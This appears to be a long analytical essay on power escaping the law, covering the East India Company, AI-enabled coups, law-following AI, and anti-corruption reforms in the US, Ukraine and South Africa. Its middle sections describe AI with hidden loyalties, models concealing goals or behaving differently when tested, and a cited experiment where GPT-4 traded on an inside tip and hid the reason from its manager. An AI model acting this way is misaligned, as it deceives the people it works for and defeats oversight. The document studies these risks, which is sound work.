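One reason for the delay was that many members held Company stock, and others had made fortunes in its service and bought their way into Parliament. In 1767 the chancellor of the exchequer, Charles Townshend, speculated in the stock while helping to decide how much the government should demand from the Company. In 1773 the House of Commons found that Robert Clive, who had conquered Bengal and was now a member, had taken £234,000 there, but it then resolved that he had served his country well.

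Ten years later, Charles James Fox proposed handing the government of India to seven commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill. It passed the Commons but failed in the Lords after the king let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, ran from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal.

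But financial interests didn't always work against reform. In 1772 shareholders needed a rescue, which made it easier for ministers to attach conditions. The state had its own reason to be lenient, since the Company had agreed in 1767 to pay it £400,000 a year. And some opponents of Fox's bill feared that his allies would get control of the Company's lucrative appointments, a reasonable objection to moving power from a company to politicians. Members' shareholdings probably slowed reform, but it is hard to say by how many years.

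The Company's army did not protect it from Parliament, because the directors and their property were in London. The Company also needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years, and it relied on the Royal Navy. In 1788, when the directors refused to pay for regiments that ministers wanted to send to India, Parliament passed an act requiring them to pay. An AI company's executives and data centres would often be just as exposed. But a company with plenty of cash and no charter to renew would give legislators fewer occasions to impose conditions.

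In 1857 most of the Indian troops in the Company's Bengal army mutinied or had to be disarmed, and Parliament ended the Company's rule the following year. The mutineers were not trying to enforce British law, and many wanted the British gone. The transfer to the Crown did not bring Indians the rule of law, since the Crown went on governing them without their consent. Still, the Company could not rule without soldiers, and the mutiny made it impossible to ignore how badly it had governed.

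### Replacing the people who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence on people. They think the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and they describe three dangers:

- AI systems could replace soldiers and officials and answer to one office-holder. This could happen quite openly, for instance if a head of state insisted during an international crisis that military systems obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settled what they should do when his orders conflicted with the law.
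- AI systems could have hidden loyalties. They would appear to serve the public but would secretly favour whoever had arranged this. If AI systems help build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.
- A few people could have exclusive access to much stronger AI than anyone else, and use it for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research.

The argument about replacing people rests partly on how many separate decisions a coup requires. Suppose it needs ten unit commanders, each of whom would refuse one time in five. If they decide independently, all ten obey only about 11% of the time. If AI replaces seven of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 51%. If copies of a single AI system command all ten units, the coup depends on one decision. Even if that system would also refuse one time in five, all ten units obey 80% of the time.

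Real commanders watch one another, so when one refuses, others are more likely to refuse too. But each additional person who learns of the plan is another chance for it to fail. Refusal by copies of one system would also be all-or-nothing, since a system that reliably refused would do so in all ten units.

All three dangers require AI much more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the argument in April 2025. Open and hidden loyalty also require governments and armed forces to use such systems in important roles. No country has yet replaced most of its soldiers or officials with AI. Exclusive access could arise earlier than the other two because a developer only has to keep its best model to itself.

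Some sceptics would say armed forces are cautious buyers and will insist that their systems follow the law. Forethought agrees that developers will probably face pressure to build them that way, and that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But a popular leader could overcome this pressure, or an arms race could lead to hurried decisions. Yoon had no trouble finding generals who would help him, even in South Korea, a well-established democracy.

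Another objection is that a plotter's opponents would have strong AI too. This is a good reason to expect less danger if several developers are about equally capable, and Forethought accepts that a single leading project would make a coup significantly more likely. But opponents may not be able to use their AI in time. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

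It is also unclear whether anyone could make an AI system reliably loyal to one person, since developers still have trouble getting models to do what they intend. A would-be dictator might end up with a system that acted against him. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but others might not notice the problem until after they had taken power. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it, but such models are still far from being able to pass an army's security checks.

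The argument for open loyalty seems the strongest of the three, because it extends something we can already observe. Yoon failed partly because he needed people, and he would have needed fewer if machines had guarded the gates. The argument for hidden loyalty depends more on a guess about how good future testing will be.

Forethought's proposed remedies include buying military AI from several suppliers, auditing models for hidden loyalties and programming AI to follow the law.

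### Building refusal into the machine

AI systems that replace soldiers could be designed to refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers do. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for such systems in *Law-Following AI*. They contrast law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to the person it works for and will break the law for them. They would have the law place duties directly on AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps), without necessarily giving them any rights. They think law-following AI matters most in government, where officials who refuse unlawful orders have been an important safeguard.

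Such an AI could treat the ban on murder as more important than a parking rule. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law. For instance, a system in a defence ministry would refuse to detain legislators, and one at Northgate would refuse to falsify a safety test.

Crimes usually require a guilty mind, though, and nobody knows whether an AI has one. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes two ways around this. Lawmakers could write new definitions of intent and reasonable care for machines, or developers could design AI to avoid any conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. AI safety laws in California and New York already use wording similar to the second approach to describe some of the dangers.

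It is harder to decide whose reading of the law the AI should use. If it used its controller's, a minister could get it to carry out almost any order by finding a lawyer willing to call the order legal. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department defined torture so narrowly that, in their view, the CIA could lawfully waterboard prisoners. An AI that treated their main opinion as binding would have cooperated until the department withdrew it two years later.

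An AI that relied on its own reading of the law would be acting as a judge without having been appointed. Every copy of it would also make the same mistakes. Kolt points out that many legal AI systems will likely run on the same few models, so they could share biases even if they came from different suppliers.

A third possibility is for the AI to predict what an independent court would decide. The judges would still make the final decision, but the AI often has to act long before they rule. In Seoul the Constitutional Court took four months to find martial law unlawful, while a system guarding the Assembly would have had minutes to act. Parts of the question were easy, though, because the constitution lists what martial law may restrict, including the press and the powers of the executive and the courts, and the Assembly is not on the list. So a system could have let the members in without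 deciding whether the emergency was genuine.

When the law is unclear, the AI could weigh the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that a court would find the order unlawful, *H* the harm of obeying an unlawful order, and *D* the harm of refusing a lawful one. The AI should refuse when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If the order is to close a parliament, and wrongly obeying would be 50 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the AI should refuse whenever *p*, the probability that obeying would be wrong, is above about 2%. If the order is to shoot down an incoming missile, and wrongly refusing would be nine times as bad as wrongly obeying, it should refuse only when *p* is above 90%. Someone has to choose these weights in advance, and that choice is as political as writing a statute. If an order can wait, it would be simpler for the AI to pause until a court has ruled.

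A law-following AI workforce could also make court orders easier to carry out. Suppose a judge orders Northgate to stop training its next model, and AI systems do most of the work. If they obey the order, the training stops whether or not the company's president agrees.

But this works only if the systems learn of the order. Northgate could keep the news from them, or show them a forged ruling that allowed the training to continue. The soldiers in Seoul had phones, and some could see for themselves that they were facing legislators and office staff. Even an AI that reliably follows the law might help its controller break it if it sees only what he shows it. Courts would need a secure way to reach the systems directly, which would be a tempting target for hackers.

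### Whether models refuse in tests

A few experiments have examined whether AI models will break rules for the people they work for. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a struggling company. The model received an inside tip along with a warning that management disapproved of insider trading. Although nobody had ordered it to break the law, it traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs and usually hid the reason from its manager afterwards.

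Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, come closer to testing whether AI refusal could replace human refusal. They had participants delegate tasks such as reporting die rolls, where a false report earned more money, and compared how human agents and several AI models responded. When told to cheat outright, the models complied much more often than people did. Explicitly banning cheating in that task reduced the models' compliance considerably, while more general appeals to honesty reduced it less.

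These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave quite differently. The stakes were small or imaginary, and none of the experiments tested how a model responds when an official orders it to detain someone. The results are mainly a reason not to assume that AI will refuse every order a person would have refused.

Kolt describes more recent tests by his research group of whether AI agents engage in insider trading, deceptive marketing and copyright violations. He reports that telling an agent to comply with the relevant law sometimes improves its behaviour. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that a different instruction could make the behaviour worse.

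Good results would also be hard to interpret. If a system refuses all of 1,000 unlawful test orders, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. That estimate assumes that real orders resemble the tests, but a system with a hidden loyalty might fail only when one particular person gives the order. Kolt adds that models can often recognize tests and may behave differently during them, and that a superhuman system might break the law in ways its examiners cannot detect.

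One response is to use AI systems to examine other AI systems, as developers already do for some safety tests. These systems can check far more behaviour than people can, but an examining system could have the same faults or hidden loyalty as the one it examines. Outsiders would also need access to the system being tested, which a defence ministry could refuse on grounds of secrecy.

Developers have also written some related rules. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. Anthropic forbids Claude to help with any extreme attempt of this kind, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Kolt notes, however, that the constitution's absolute constraints do not include general compliance with the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that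 lawmakers could require every model's constitution to begin with a common section that takes precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests that the law could be that section.

### The controller can change it

The most obvious objection to law-following AI is that whoever controls a model can usually retrain it. A head of state could order a version that doesn't refuse illegal orders, much as the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on Claude. A company president could do the same with his own models without anyone's permission.

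However, retraining takes time and may leave evidence. The Korean court found that Yeo had been preparing for martial law for a long time, so a plotter like him might well have had time to retrain the systems. But he would have had to order the change before the coup, and engineers or auditors might have noticed and reported it. A leader who decided on martial law only that evening would have had systems that refused his orders. This protection would weaken if AI also did the retraining, unless those systems refused to remove the safeguards.

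Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on his way to power, but argues that some would be hard for him to remove alone. For example, a supplier might enforce its terms through technical means, or a legislature might have its own inspectors. Leaders may also be less likely to consider a coup if they never see an easy opportunity. That seems plausible for an official tempted by circumstances, but less so for someone who has wanted absolute power for years.

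### Bad laws, and laws enforced too well

A law-following AI system also follows bad laws, and someone who controls the legislature has little need to give unlawful orders. When Fidesz forced out Hungary's senior judges by lowering their retirement age, a law-following AI in the justice ministry would have processed the retirements.

People can refuse orders on moral grounds as well as legal ones. In 1989 Harald Jäger, an East German border officer, opened a crossing in the Berlin Wall without authorisation because he did not want the crowd to get hurt. A system that refused only illegal orders would have kept the gate shut. Developers could train AI to refuse some lawful orders on moral grounds, but they would then be deciding which lawful orders a government could carry out, and many people who admire Jäger would object to that.

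Kolt raises another problem, which would arise if governments used AI to enforce the law as well as obey it. Police today miss most minor offences, which leaves people some room to protest and break unjust laws. AI could make enforcement nearly perfect. People who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before they could get their case to court, and civil disobedience might become impossible. Whoever directed the enforcement would also gain a great deal of power, because they could tell the systems which laws to ignore.

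The military decree that night in Seoul banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. If drones had enforced it perfectly, they would have stopped the members at the fence, and there would have been no vote to end martial law.

AI may also help to write the law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had drafted, and the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI in legislation nationally. Kolt worries that a system meant to obey the law could end up shaping it, possibly in terms that people can no longer understand. A company that supplied both the drafting system and the systems subject to the new rules would have a better chance than almost any lobbyist to shape those rules in its own favour.

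These objections apply much more to AI that enforces the law on other people than to AI that only refuses to break it. A system can refuse to drag a legislator out of a chamber without fining everyone who litters. A legislature could require such refusals and forbid mass enforcement. But if a government already owned a system capable of both, someone the government did not control would have to make it follow those rules.

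## Where law regained ground against concentrated power

People outside a government's control have sometimes made that government, or the companies it protected, obey the law again. American reformers did this to the industrial trusts before the First World War, and Ukrainians and South Africans have partly done it to their leaders since 2014. It took years in each country, and the powerful kept much of what they had.

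### The United States, 1887 to 1914

The American reforms began in the states. Massachusetts appointed a railroad commission in 1869, and Glaeser and Shleifer trace how agencies like it took over from courts that rich companies could buy, intimidate or outlast. But in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys across state lines. That left interstate regulation to Congress, which passed the Interstate Commerce Act the next year.

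The Interstate Commerce Act banned unreasonable railway rates and secret discounts and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints. It left unclear who could set rates, and in 1897 the Supreme Court held that the commission could not. By 1905 the railways had won 15 of the 16 commission cases the court had decided. Congress let the commission set maximum rates in 1906, nineteen years after creating it and well before the commission grew close to the industry.

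The Sherman Act of 1890, which banned monopolising and combinations in restraint of trade, had an equally weak start. Only one member of Congress voted against it, perhaps because nobody knew what effect it would have. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the sugar trust keep four refineries that gave it about 98% of the country's refining, ruling that manufacturing was not interstate commerce. That year it also upheld a jail sentence for Eugene Debs, who had led a railway strike in defiance of an injunction that a lower court had based on the Sherman Act. Three presidents brought only 18 cases under the act between 1890 and 1901, several of them against unions.

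The act may even have encouraged consolidation at first. In the late 1890s, the court struck down price-fixing agreements between separate companies, which gave companies that wanted to stop competing a reason to merge instead. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904.

Enforcement of the Sherman Act increased under Theodore Roosevelt, who became president in September 1901 after an assassin killed William McKinley. Two months later, the banker J. P. Morgan and the railway owners James J. Hill and E. H. Harriman put two competing railways under one holding company, Northern Securities. Roosevelt had his attorney general sue without first warning Wall Street. Morgan reportedly went to the White House and suggested that their lawyers settle the matter between them, but Roosevelt refused. In 1903 Congress gave the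 Justice Department money for antitrust cases and a faster route to the Supreme Court, which ordered the company dissolved in March 1904 by five votes to four. If McKinley had lived, or one justice in the majority had voted the other way, the Sherman Act might have remained ineffective for much longer.

The case against Standard Oil took more preparation. The journalist Ida Tarbell began publishing a long investigation of the company in 1902, and in 1906 a new federal Bureau of Corporations, which could demand documents, reported that Standard was still getting secret railway rates. The government sued that November. In a separate case in 1907, a judge fined the company's Indiana subsidiary $29 million, an enormous sum at the time, but an appeals court threw out the fine a year later. The 1906 suit succeeded in May 1911, when the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into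 34 companies.

Two other reforms dealt with the trusts' influence over politicians. In 1905 a New York inquiry found that life insurers had been giving policyholders' money to Republican campaigns, including Roosevelt's. Congress banned corporate gifts to federal campaigns in 1907 but set up no agency to enforce the ban, and company owners could still give as individuals.

State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, so a company that controlled a legislature could also pick a senator. The Senate showed little interest in changing this, so reformers got state legislators to promise to elect whoever won a popular vote. By 1912 nearly thirty states had some such arrangement, and many senators, who now owed their seats to voters, had less reason to resist direct election. Congress proposed the Seventeenth Amendment, which requires it, that year, and the states ratified it in 1913.

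Some of the reformers came to office by accident. Glaeser and Shleifer retell Lincoln Steffens's story of Joseph Folk, whom the Democratic machine in St. Louis put on its ticket by mistake. Once elected prosecutor, he began jailing corrupt officials from both parties. The machine planned to tempt him with future rewards, threaten him, search his past and pay witnesses to stay out of town. Missouri's voters elected him governor in 1904.

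### What the trusts kept

When the Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies, shareholders received shares in all of them. John D. Rockefeller still owned about a quarter of most of the companies, and he became richer as the share prices rose. Standard Oil's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90% to under two-thirds before the ruling, mainly because rivals had found oil in Texas and elsewhere. New oil fields probably did more than the ruling to weaken its monopoly.

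In its 1911 decision, the court also ruled that the Sherman Act banned only "unreasonable" restraints of trade, which gave judges more room to allow large companies. In 1920 it refused to break up US Steel. Hill kept running both northern railways, and their successors merged with official approval in 1970. Finance remained just as concentrated. A congressional inquiry reported in 1913 that men from J. P. Morgan & Co. and four allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 corporations.

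Reform did little for Americans who could not vote. In the same years, Southern states took the vote from almost all their Black citizens, so the direct election of senators gave those citizens no new power over their senators.

Still, by 1911 a large company could no longer reasonably assume, as it could in 1895, that the federal government would leave it alone. Congress reinforced the change in 1914 with a second antitrust law, the Clayton Act, and a permanent agency, the Federal Trade Commission.

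### Ukraine builds new institutions

After months of protest, Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled the country in February 2014. Few Ukrainians trusted the existing prosecutors or judges to deal with corrupt officials, so reformers built a separate set of institutions:

- The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), which investigates senior officials, began work in 2015.
- The Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office, which supervises those investigations and takes the cases to court, followed later that year.
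- The High Anti-Corruption Court, which tries them, opened in September 2019.

For four years the bureau had to bring its cases to ordinary courts, where many stalled. Parliament created the special court in 2018 mainly because the International Monetary Fund and other foreign lenders insisted on it.

Woodrow Wilson, whom Glaeser and Shleifer quote on the American courts, thought that choosing judges well mattered more than being able to remove them. Ukraine took this idea further than any other country. A panel of six foreign experts examined the candidates for the new court. If at least three experts doubted a candidate's integrity, the panel met with the Ukrainian commission that selects judges. The candidate then needed a majority of the joint meeting, including at least three of the experts, so any four experts could block a candidate.

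The panel's head, Anthony Hooper, called this "an effective veto", according to Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. The experts first used the procedure in January 2019, against eight candidates (Ukrinform's *International experts initiate veto on eight candidates for Ukraine's Anti-Corruption Court*). By the end of the month, about 40 candidates had failed or withdrawn.

Strict selection also leaves posts empty. Transparency International Ukraine (2025) reported that a later contest filled only two of 25 vacancies. In the next one, 205 people applied for 23 posts and 73 passed the examination, according to the High Qualification Commission of Judges of Ukraine's *Competition for the High Anti-Corruption Court* (2026). After 69 interviews, the foreign experts and the commission chose 22 candidates.

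### What the new court has done

In its first seven years the court delivered 431 verdicts on 601 people, by Transparency International Ukraine's count. Of these verdicts, 398 were convictions, slightly more than half of them from plea agreements. The pace has picked up, with 109 verdicts in 2025 and 65 in the first half of 2026, when the court convicted 82 people and acquitted eight.

The bureau's figure for that half-year is lower, at 55 guilty verdicts against 76 people (NABU's *360 new cases, 107 suspects, 76 convicted*). The bureau counted only verdicts that had come into force, and the court also hears cases from other agencies. The people convicted included four of the country's highest officials, 11 heads of state companies, four judges and two prosecutors, according to Glavcom's *НАБУ і САП відрапортували про вироки топпосадовцям за пів року* (2026).

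These are real results against people whom ordinary courts had seldom held to account. But until recently, few of the defendants came from the centre of power. By June 2025 the court had convicted 258 people, according to The Kyiv Independent, none of them a top official from the president's office. The one minister among them had served under Yanukovych and was only fined. Dzerkalo Tyzhnia's *Корупція без ґрат* reports that the share of the court's convicts who go to prison has fallen to 25%.

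The court is also slow. Detectives arrested Roman Nasirov, the head of the tax service, in March 2017, and his six-year sentence became final only in 2026. Unresolved cases rose from 149 in 2019 to 327 in 2025, according to Dzerkalo Tyzhnia's *ВАКС набирає темп* (2026). They then fell for the first time, to 322. The court heard 72 cases in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would need more than two years to clear the backlog even if no new cases arrived.

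### Nine days in July 2025

In June 2025 the bureau charged Oleksiy Chernyshov, a deputy prime minister close to President Volodymyr Zelensky. On July 21 the security service and other prosecutors searched the homes of bureau employees, saying Russia had infiltrated the bureau. The next day parliament, with 263 votes in favor, passed a law that let the prosecutor general take cases away from the bureau, give its detectives binding orders and close investigations of top officials. Zelensky signed it within hours. He said the agencies had to be free of Russian influence and some of their cases had stalled for years.

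Crowds gathered that evening in Kyiv, Lviv and other cities, in the first large protests against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. The European Commission demanded an explanation, and European officials warned that the law endangered Ukraine's application to join the EU. On July 31 parliament restored the agencies' independence by 331 votes to none, and many members must have voted for both laws.

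This is close to what Weingast's theory predicts, since the law was public and easy to understand. We can't tell whether the protests or the European pressure would have been enough alone. The wartime government could not easily ignore either, because it depended on its citizens to fight and on European money to pay its bills.

The government faced few consequences for trying to end the agencies' independence. A year later Oleksandr Klymenko, the head of the specialised prosecutor's office, said that the people behind the attempt had received rewards and promotions (Dzerkalo Tyzhnia's *Ті, хто намагався знищити незалежність НАБУ і САП, отримали заохочення та підвищення* (2026)).

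### The energy case

In November 2025 the bureau announced an investigation it called Midas. Investigators say that contractors of Energoatom, the state nuclear power company, had to pay kickbacks of 10% to 15% of a contract's value. Those that refused could lose their supplier status or wait indefinitely for payment. NV's *Midas case* (2026) reports that the participants called this "the barrier". Between 2020 and 2025, more than $111 million and €12 million passed through the office that laundered the money, according to Shpodareva's *НАБУ завершило розслідування справи “Мідас”* (2026).

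One alleged organiser, Timur Mindich, had co-founded the television studio where Zelensky worked before entering politics. He left Ukraine the night before the searches. The president's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned later that month, and investigators have since named him as a suspect. In August 2026 they also charged Iryna Mudra, a deputy chief of staff (Sukhov, *What does Ukraine's latest corruption scandal tell us about how Zelensky governs?*, 2026). By December, investigations and scandals had removed at least 12 people from the president's circle since the full-scale invasion, according to NV's *From Midas to Carthage* (2026).

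The bureau finished the Midas investigation in early November 2026, but the alleged organisers have yet to stand trial. In October the court approved a plea deal with Dmytro Basov, Energoatom's former security director. He received an eight-year suspended sentence and agreed to give evidence against others. The state will confiscate assets worth more than 37 million hryvnias (about $800,000), including an oil tanker and a villa in Indonesia. This is under 1% of the money investigators say went through the laundering office, though his evidence as an insider may be more useful to them than his property.

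Critics think the bureau has promised more than it can prove. UNN's *Когда фильмы громче доказательств* (2026) points out that Energoatom does not have the legal status of a victim and that investigators have not established any loss to the company. Prosecutors can prove bribery without proving a loss, but it will then be harder to say what the scheme cost the public. Sukhov's *How Ukraine’s biggest corruption scheme persisted despite all odds* (2026) takes the opposite side, suggesting that the first arrests and sanctions changed little.

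The bureau's independence mattered again in September 2026, when its detectives charged a senior prosecutor and searched the office of the prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko. He resigned, announced charges against the bureau's director, Semen Kryvonos, and left the country on the day of the announcement, according to *Disgraced top prosecutor’s attack on anti-corruption bodies may trigger a political crisis* (Sukhov, 2026). Kryvonos called the accusations fabricated, and Kravchenko's own office described the reported charges as "not true". Under the July 2025 law, Kravchenko could probably have taken over the investigation of his own office or closed it.

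### South Africa's inquiry

South Africa already had strong independent bodies. Its 1996 constitution provides for a Constitutional Court and a Public Protector, who investigates misconduct by officials. In March 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported on work at President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla that had been described as security improvements. The work included a swimming pool, an amphitheatre, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run, and she expected it to cost the state R246 million. She told Zuma to repay a reasonable part of the cost.

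He did not. His police minister concluded that Zuma owed nothing, saying the pool was for fighting fires, and the governing African National Congress (ANC) used its majority in parliament to accept his finding. Two opposition parties went to court. On March 31, 2016, the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that the Public Protector's orders were binding unless a court set them aside, and that both the president and the National Assembly had breached the constitution. The Treasury set Zuma's share at R7.8 million, about 3% of the projected cost, and he paid it that September.

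The Nkandla judgment had effects well beyond the R7.8 million Zuma had to repay. In October 2016, just before her term ended, Madonsela completed a report on whether the Guptas, a family of businessmen close to Zuma, had influenced cabinet appointments and state contracts. She ordered a judicial inquiry and said that the chief justice, not Zuma, must choose the judge. Because of the Nkandla ruling, Zuma could not ignore her order. He had to challenge it in court, and he lost in December 2017.

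By then Zuma was losing politically too. Journalists were publishing stories from a huge collection of the Guptas' emails. That same month the ANC chose Cyril Ramaphosa as its new leader over the candidate Zuma supported, by 179 votes out of about 4,700. The party forced Zuma to resign as president in February 2018.

Judge Raymond Zondo's commission took about four years, cost around R1 billion and produced more than 5,000 pages. It found that Zuma had helped the Guptas take control of state companies. It also identified about R57 billion in tainted contracts, nearly all of them at Transnet, which runs the railways and ports, and Eskom, the electricity company. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing. Hellman and Kaufmann said in their submission to the commission that they knew of no other country that had examined state capture so systematically.

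Zuma refused to testify, and in June 2021 the Constitutional Court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for contempt. He turned himself in shortly before the deadline for his arrest. More than 350 people died in the riots and looting that followed. The prison service released him on medical parole after two months. A court later found the parole unlawful, but when he reported back to prison in 2023, officials freed him within hours under a scheme to reduce overcrowding. The judges had shown that they could jail a former president, but other officials decided how long he stayed in prison.

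### Few convictions

Cruywagen (2026), in *Zondo exposed the corruption; now Madlanga is closing the net*, counts only three significant convictions that came directly from the Zondo commission's evidence. Some of the people it implicated still sit in parliament. The government's count is slightly better, with six completed cases, all ending in convictions, and 15 still before the courts (SAnews, *Government recovers R17.2 billion linked to state capture*, 2026). The government probably includes cases that rest partly on other evidence.

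Recovering money has been easier. By late November 2026 the government had recovered R17.2 billion, about 17 times what the inquiry cost. A civil claim requires less proof than a prosecution, and a large company may prefer repaying a contract to defending it in public. *What society gained from South Africa's anti-corruption commissions* (Tsotetsi, 2026) put the total at roughly R11 billion in July, so the figure may depend on who is counting.

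South African prosecutors have been unable to bring the Guptas themselves to trial. Police in Dubai arrested two of the brothers in 2022, but a court there refused to extradite them.

In August 2026, a senior prosecutor in the anti-corruption directorate told a newer inquiry, the Madlanga Commission, that the directorate's former head, Andrea Johnson, had sidelined experienced colleagues in a major case against police intelligence officers (Mabasa (2026), in *Johnson sidelined senior prosecutors in Crime Intelligence arrests, commission hears*). Cruywagen contrasts this inquiry with Zondo's because arrests, suspensions and prosecutions began within months of the Madlanga Commission's first hearings. South Africa might have got more convictions from the Zondo Commission if prosecutors had been ready to act while witnesses were still testifying.

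Prevention has gone slowly too. Four years after Zondo reported, South Africa still had no independent agency to police government purchasing (Grange 2026, *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*). Then the Constitutional Court, which had earlier held Zuma to the constitution, struck down his reforming successors' 2024 law on public purchasing because of how it was adopted, so the repairs will take longer. SAnews reports that the ruling affected four of the government's 60 promised reforms, and that 34 of the 60 were complete or nearly so.

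### What the recoveries had in common

| Factor | United States, 1887–1914 | Ukraine since 2014 | South Africa since 2014 | In all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival elites | Shippers, independent oil producers, reformers in both parties | Competing parties and business groups, weaker in wartime | Opposition parties and Ramaphosa's side of the ANC | Yes |
| Free press | Magazine investigations | Investigative news sites | Stories from the Guptas' emails | Yes |
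| Public mobilisation | Mostly through elections and associations | Mass protests in 2014 and 2025 | Marches, and voters leaving the ANC | Yes, in different forms |
| Outside pressure | Almost none | Strong, through loans and EU membership | Some, from investors and foreign governments | No |
| Independent bodies that had survived | Federal courts, which obstructed reform before they helped | Very few in 2014 | Public Protector and Constitutional Court | No |
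| Time taken | 14 years from the Sherman Act to Northern Securities, 21 to Standard Oil | Five years to open the court, 11 to reach the president's chief of staff | Two years to the Nkandla ruling, four to Zuma's resignation; few convictions after 12 | Slow in all three |

Rival elites seem to have mattered most when they came from the powerful person's own side. Outsiders supplied evidence and pressure, but they needed insiders' votes. Roosevelt was a Republican whose campaign took corporate money. Ramaphosa was Zuma's deputy president for nearly four years. Many of the Ukrainian legislators who restored the bureau's independence had voted to end it nine days earlier.

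The United States managed without outside pressure, so such pressure was not necessary. In Ukraine, it seems to have partly made up for the lack of independent bodies like those South Africa already had. Foreign experts kept weak candidates off the court, and foreign lenders made it expensive not to set up the court. This help lasts only as long as the government wants something from the foreigners. Zelensky has recently appointed 16 judges to the court, and Dzerkalo Tyzhnia reports that this released EU money. It is unclear how quickly a government that did not need the money would have appointed them.

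The table also doesn't show that "recovery" meant different things in different countries. American reformers mainly constrained companies, while Ukrainians and South Africans mainly constrained politicians and the businessmen around them. None of these countries had to constrain a company and a government that worked closely together and had no serious rivals.

### Countries where similar efforts failed

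This comparison is biased because it includes only recoveries. Suppose four out of five countries with captured states have a reasonably free press, whether or not they recover. Three picked at random would all have a free press about half the time, so finding one in all three recoveries is very weak evidence that it helped. The post-communist survey is better evidence because it included countries that stayed captured, and it too found less capture where civil liberties were stronger.

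Guatemala had nearly everything listed in the table. Just Security, a legal journal, names it alongside South Africa as a state that powerful people reshaped for their own benefit. From 2007, a UN-backed commission worked with local prosecutors on corruption cases. In 2015 they uncovered a customs fraud, huge crowds protested for months, and President Otto Pérez Molina resigned and went to jail. A 2016 comparison of recoveries would probably have included Guatemala.

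The next president, Jimmy Morales, turned against the commission after it investigated his relatives and his campaign's finances. The government had to renew the commission's mandate regularly, and he let it lapse in 2019. Dozens of judges and prosecutors later fled the country. Ukraine's agencies are somewhat safer because they are Ukrainian bodies with permanent status in law. A president who wants to weaken them therefore has to win a vote in parliament, though July 2025 showed that he may be able to do that in a day.

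In Italy the law failed more gradually. In 1992 magistrates in Milan began an investigation called Clean Hands, which led to thousands of prosecutions and destroyed the main governing parties. In July 1994 the new prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, issued a decree that stopped judges from holding corruption suspects before trial, but he withdrew it within about a week after a public outcry. The outcry did not last, and his later governments weakened the law less openly, by reducing the penalties for false accounting in 2002 and shortening the time limits for prosecuting many crimes in 2005. Many defendants, including Berlusconi in several cases, escaped punishment because the time limits expired.

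Ukraine has the same weakness. Dzerkalo Tyzhnia lists time limits and procedural abuse among the main threats to the anti-corruption court's progress. Parliament has put off the legal changes needed to fix some of these problems for years.

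## How far the historical cases apply to advanced AI

American reformers took 21 years to break up Standard Oil, and Ukraine's parliament is still putting off changes that the country's anti-corruption court needs. Anyone trying to constrain an AI developer, or a government with its own powerful AI, may have less time and face a tougher opponent. How well the earlier cases apply depends on how large the powerful actors are, how fast they move, how much they need other people, how visible their power is, and what a court can physically reach.

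### Size and growth

*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) found that 22 business groups accounted for about two-fifths of sales in the industries it studied, and a similar share of jobs. No AI company has a comparable hold on a national economy. 80,000 Hours notes that no company of any kind earns even 1% of world output.

AI companies and their suppliers look much larger on the stock market. Littlejohn's *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* values the five largest American technology companies at $21 trillion and puts Amazon's revenue at $750 billion a year. Littlejohn is a critic of the industry, and his totals are rough. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November 2026 worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* says that Amazon,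 Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud market, where most AI developers rent computing power.

| Who | Share of what | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's 22 largest business groups, 2003 | Sales in the industries studied | About 40% |
| Standard Oil | American oil refining | About 90% at its peak, under two-thirds by 1911 |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Cloud computing | About two-thirds |
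| Five largest US technology companies | Value of the US stock market | 27.5% |
| Anthropic, first day of trading | Value of the US stock market | About 2.3% |
| Amazon | Revenue compared with world output | About 0.6% |

These figures measure different things, and market value mostly reflects what investors expect a company to earn later. Judged by their present size, the cloud companies resemble Standard Oil more than they resemble the oligarchs, because they dominate one product that other businesses need. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, and describes them as having less economic and military power than the Company had but arguably more cultural and political influence.

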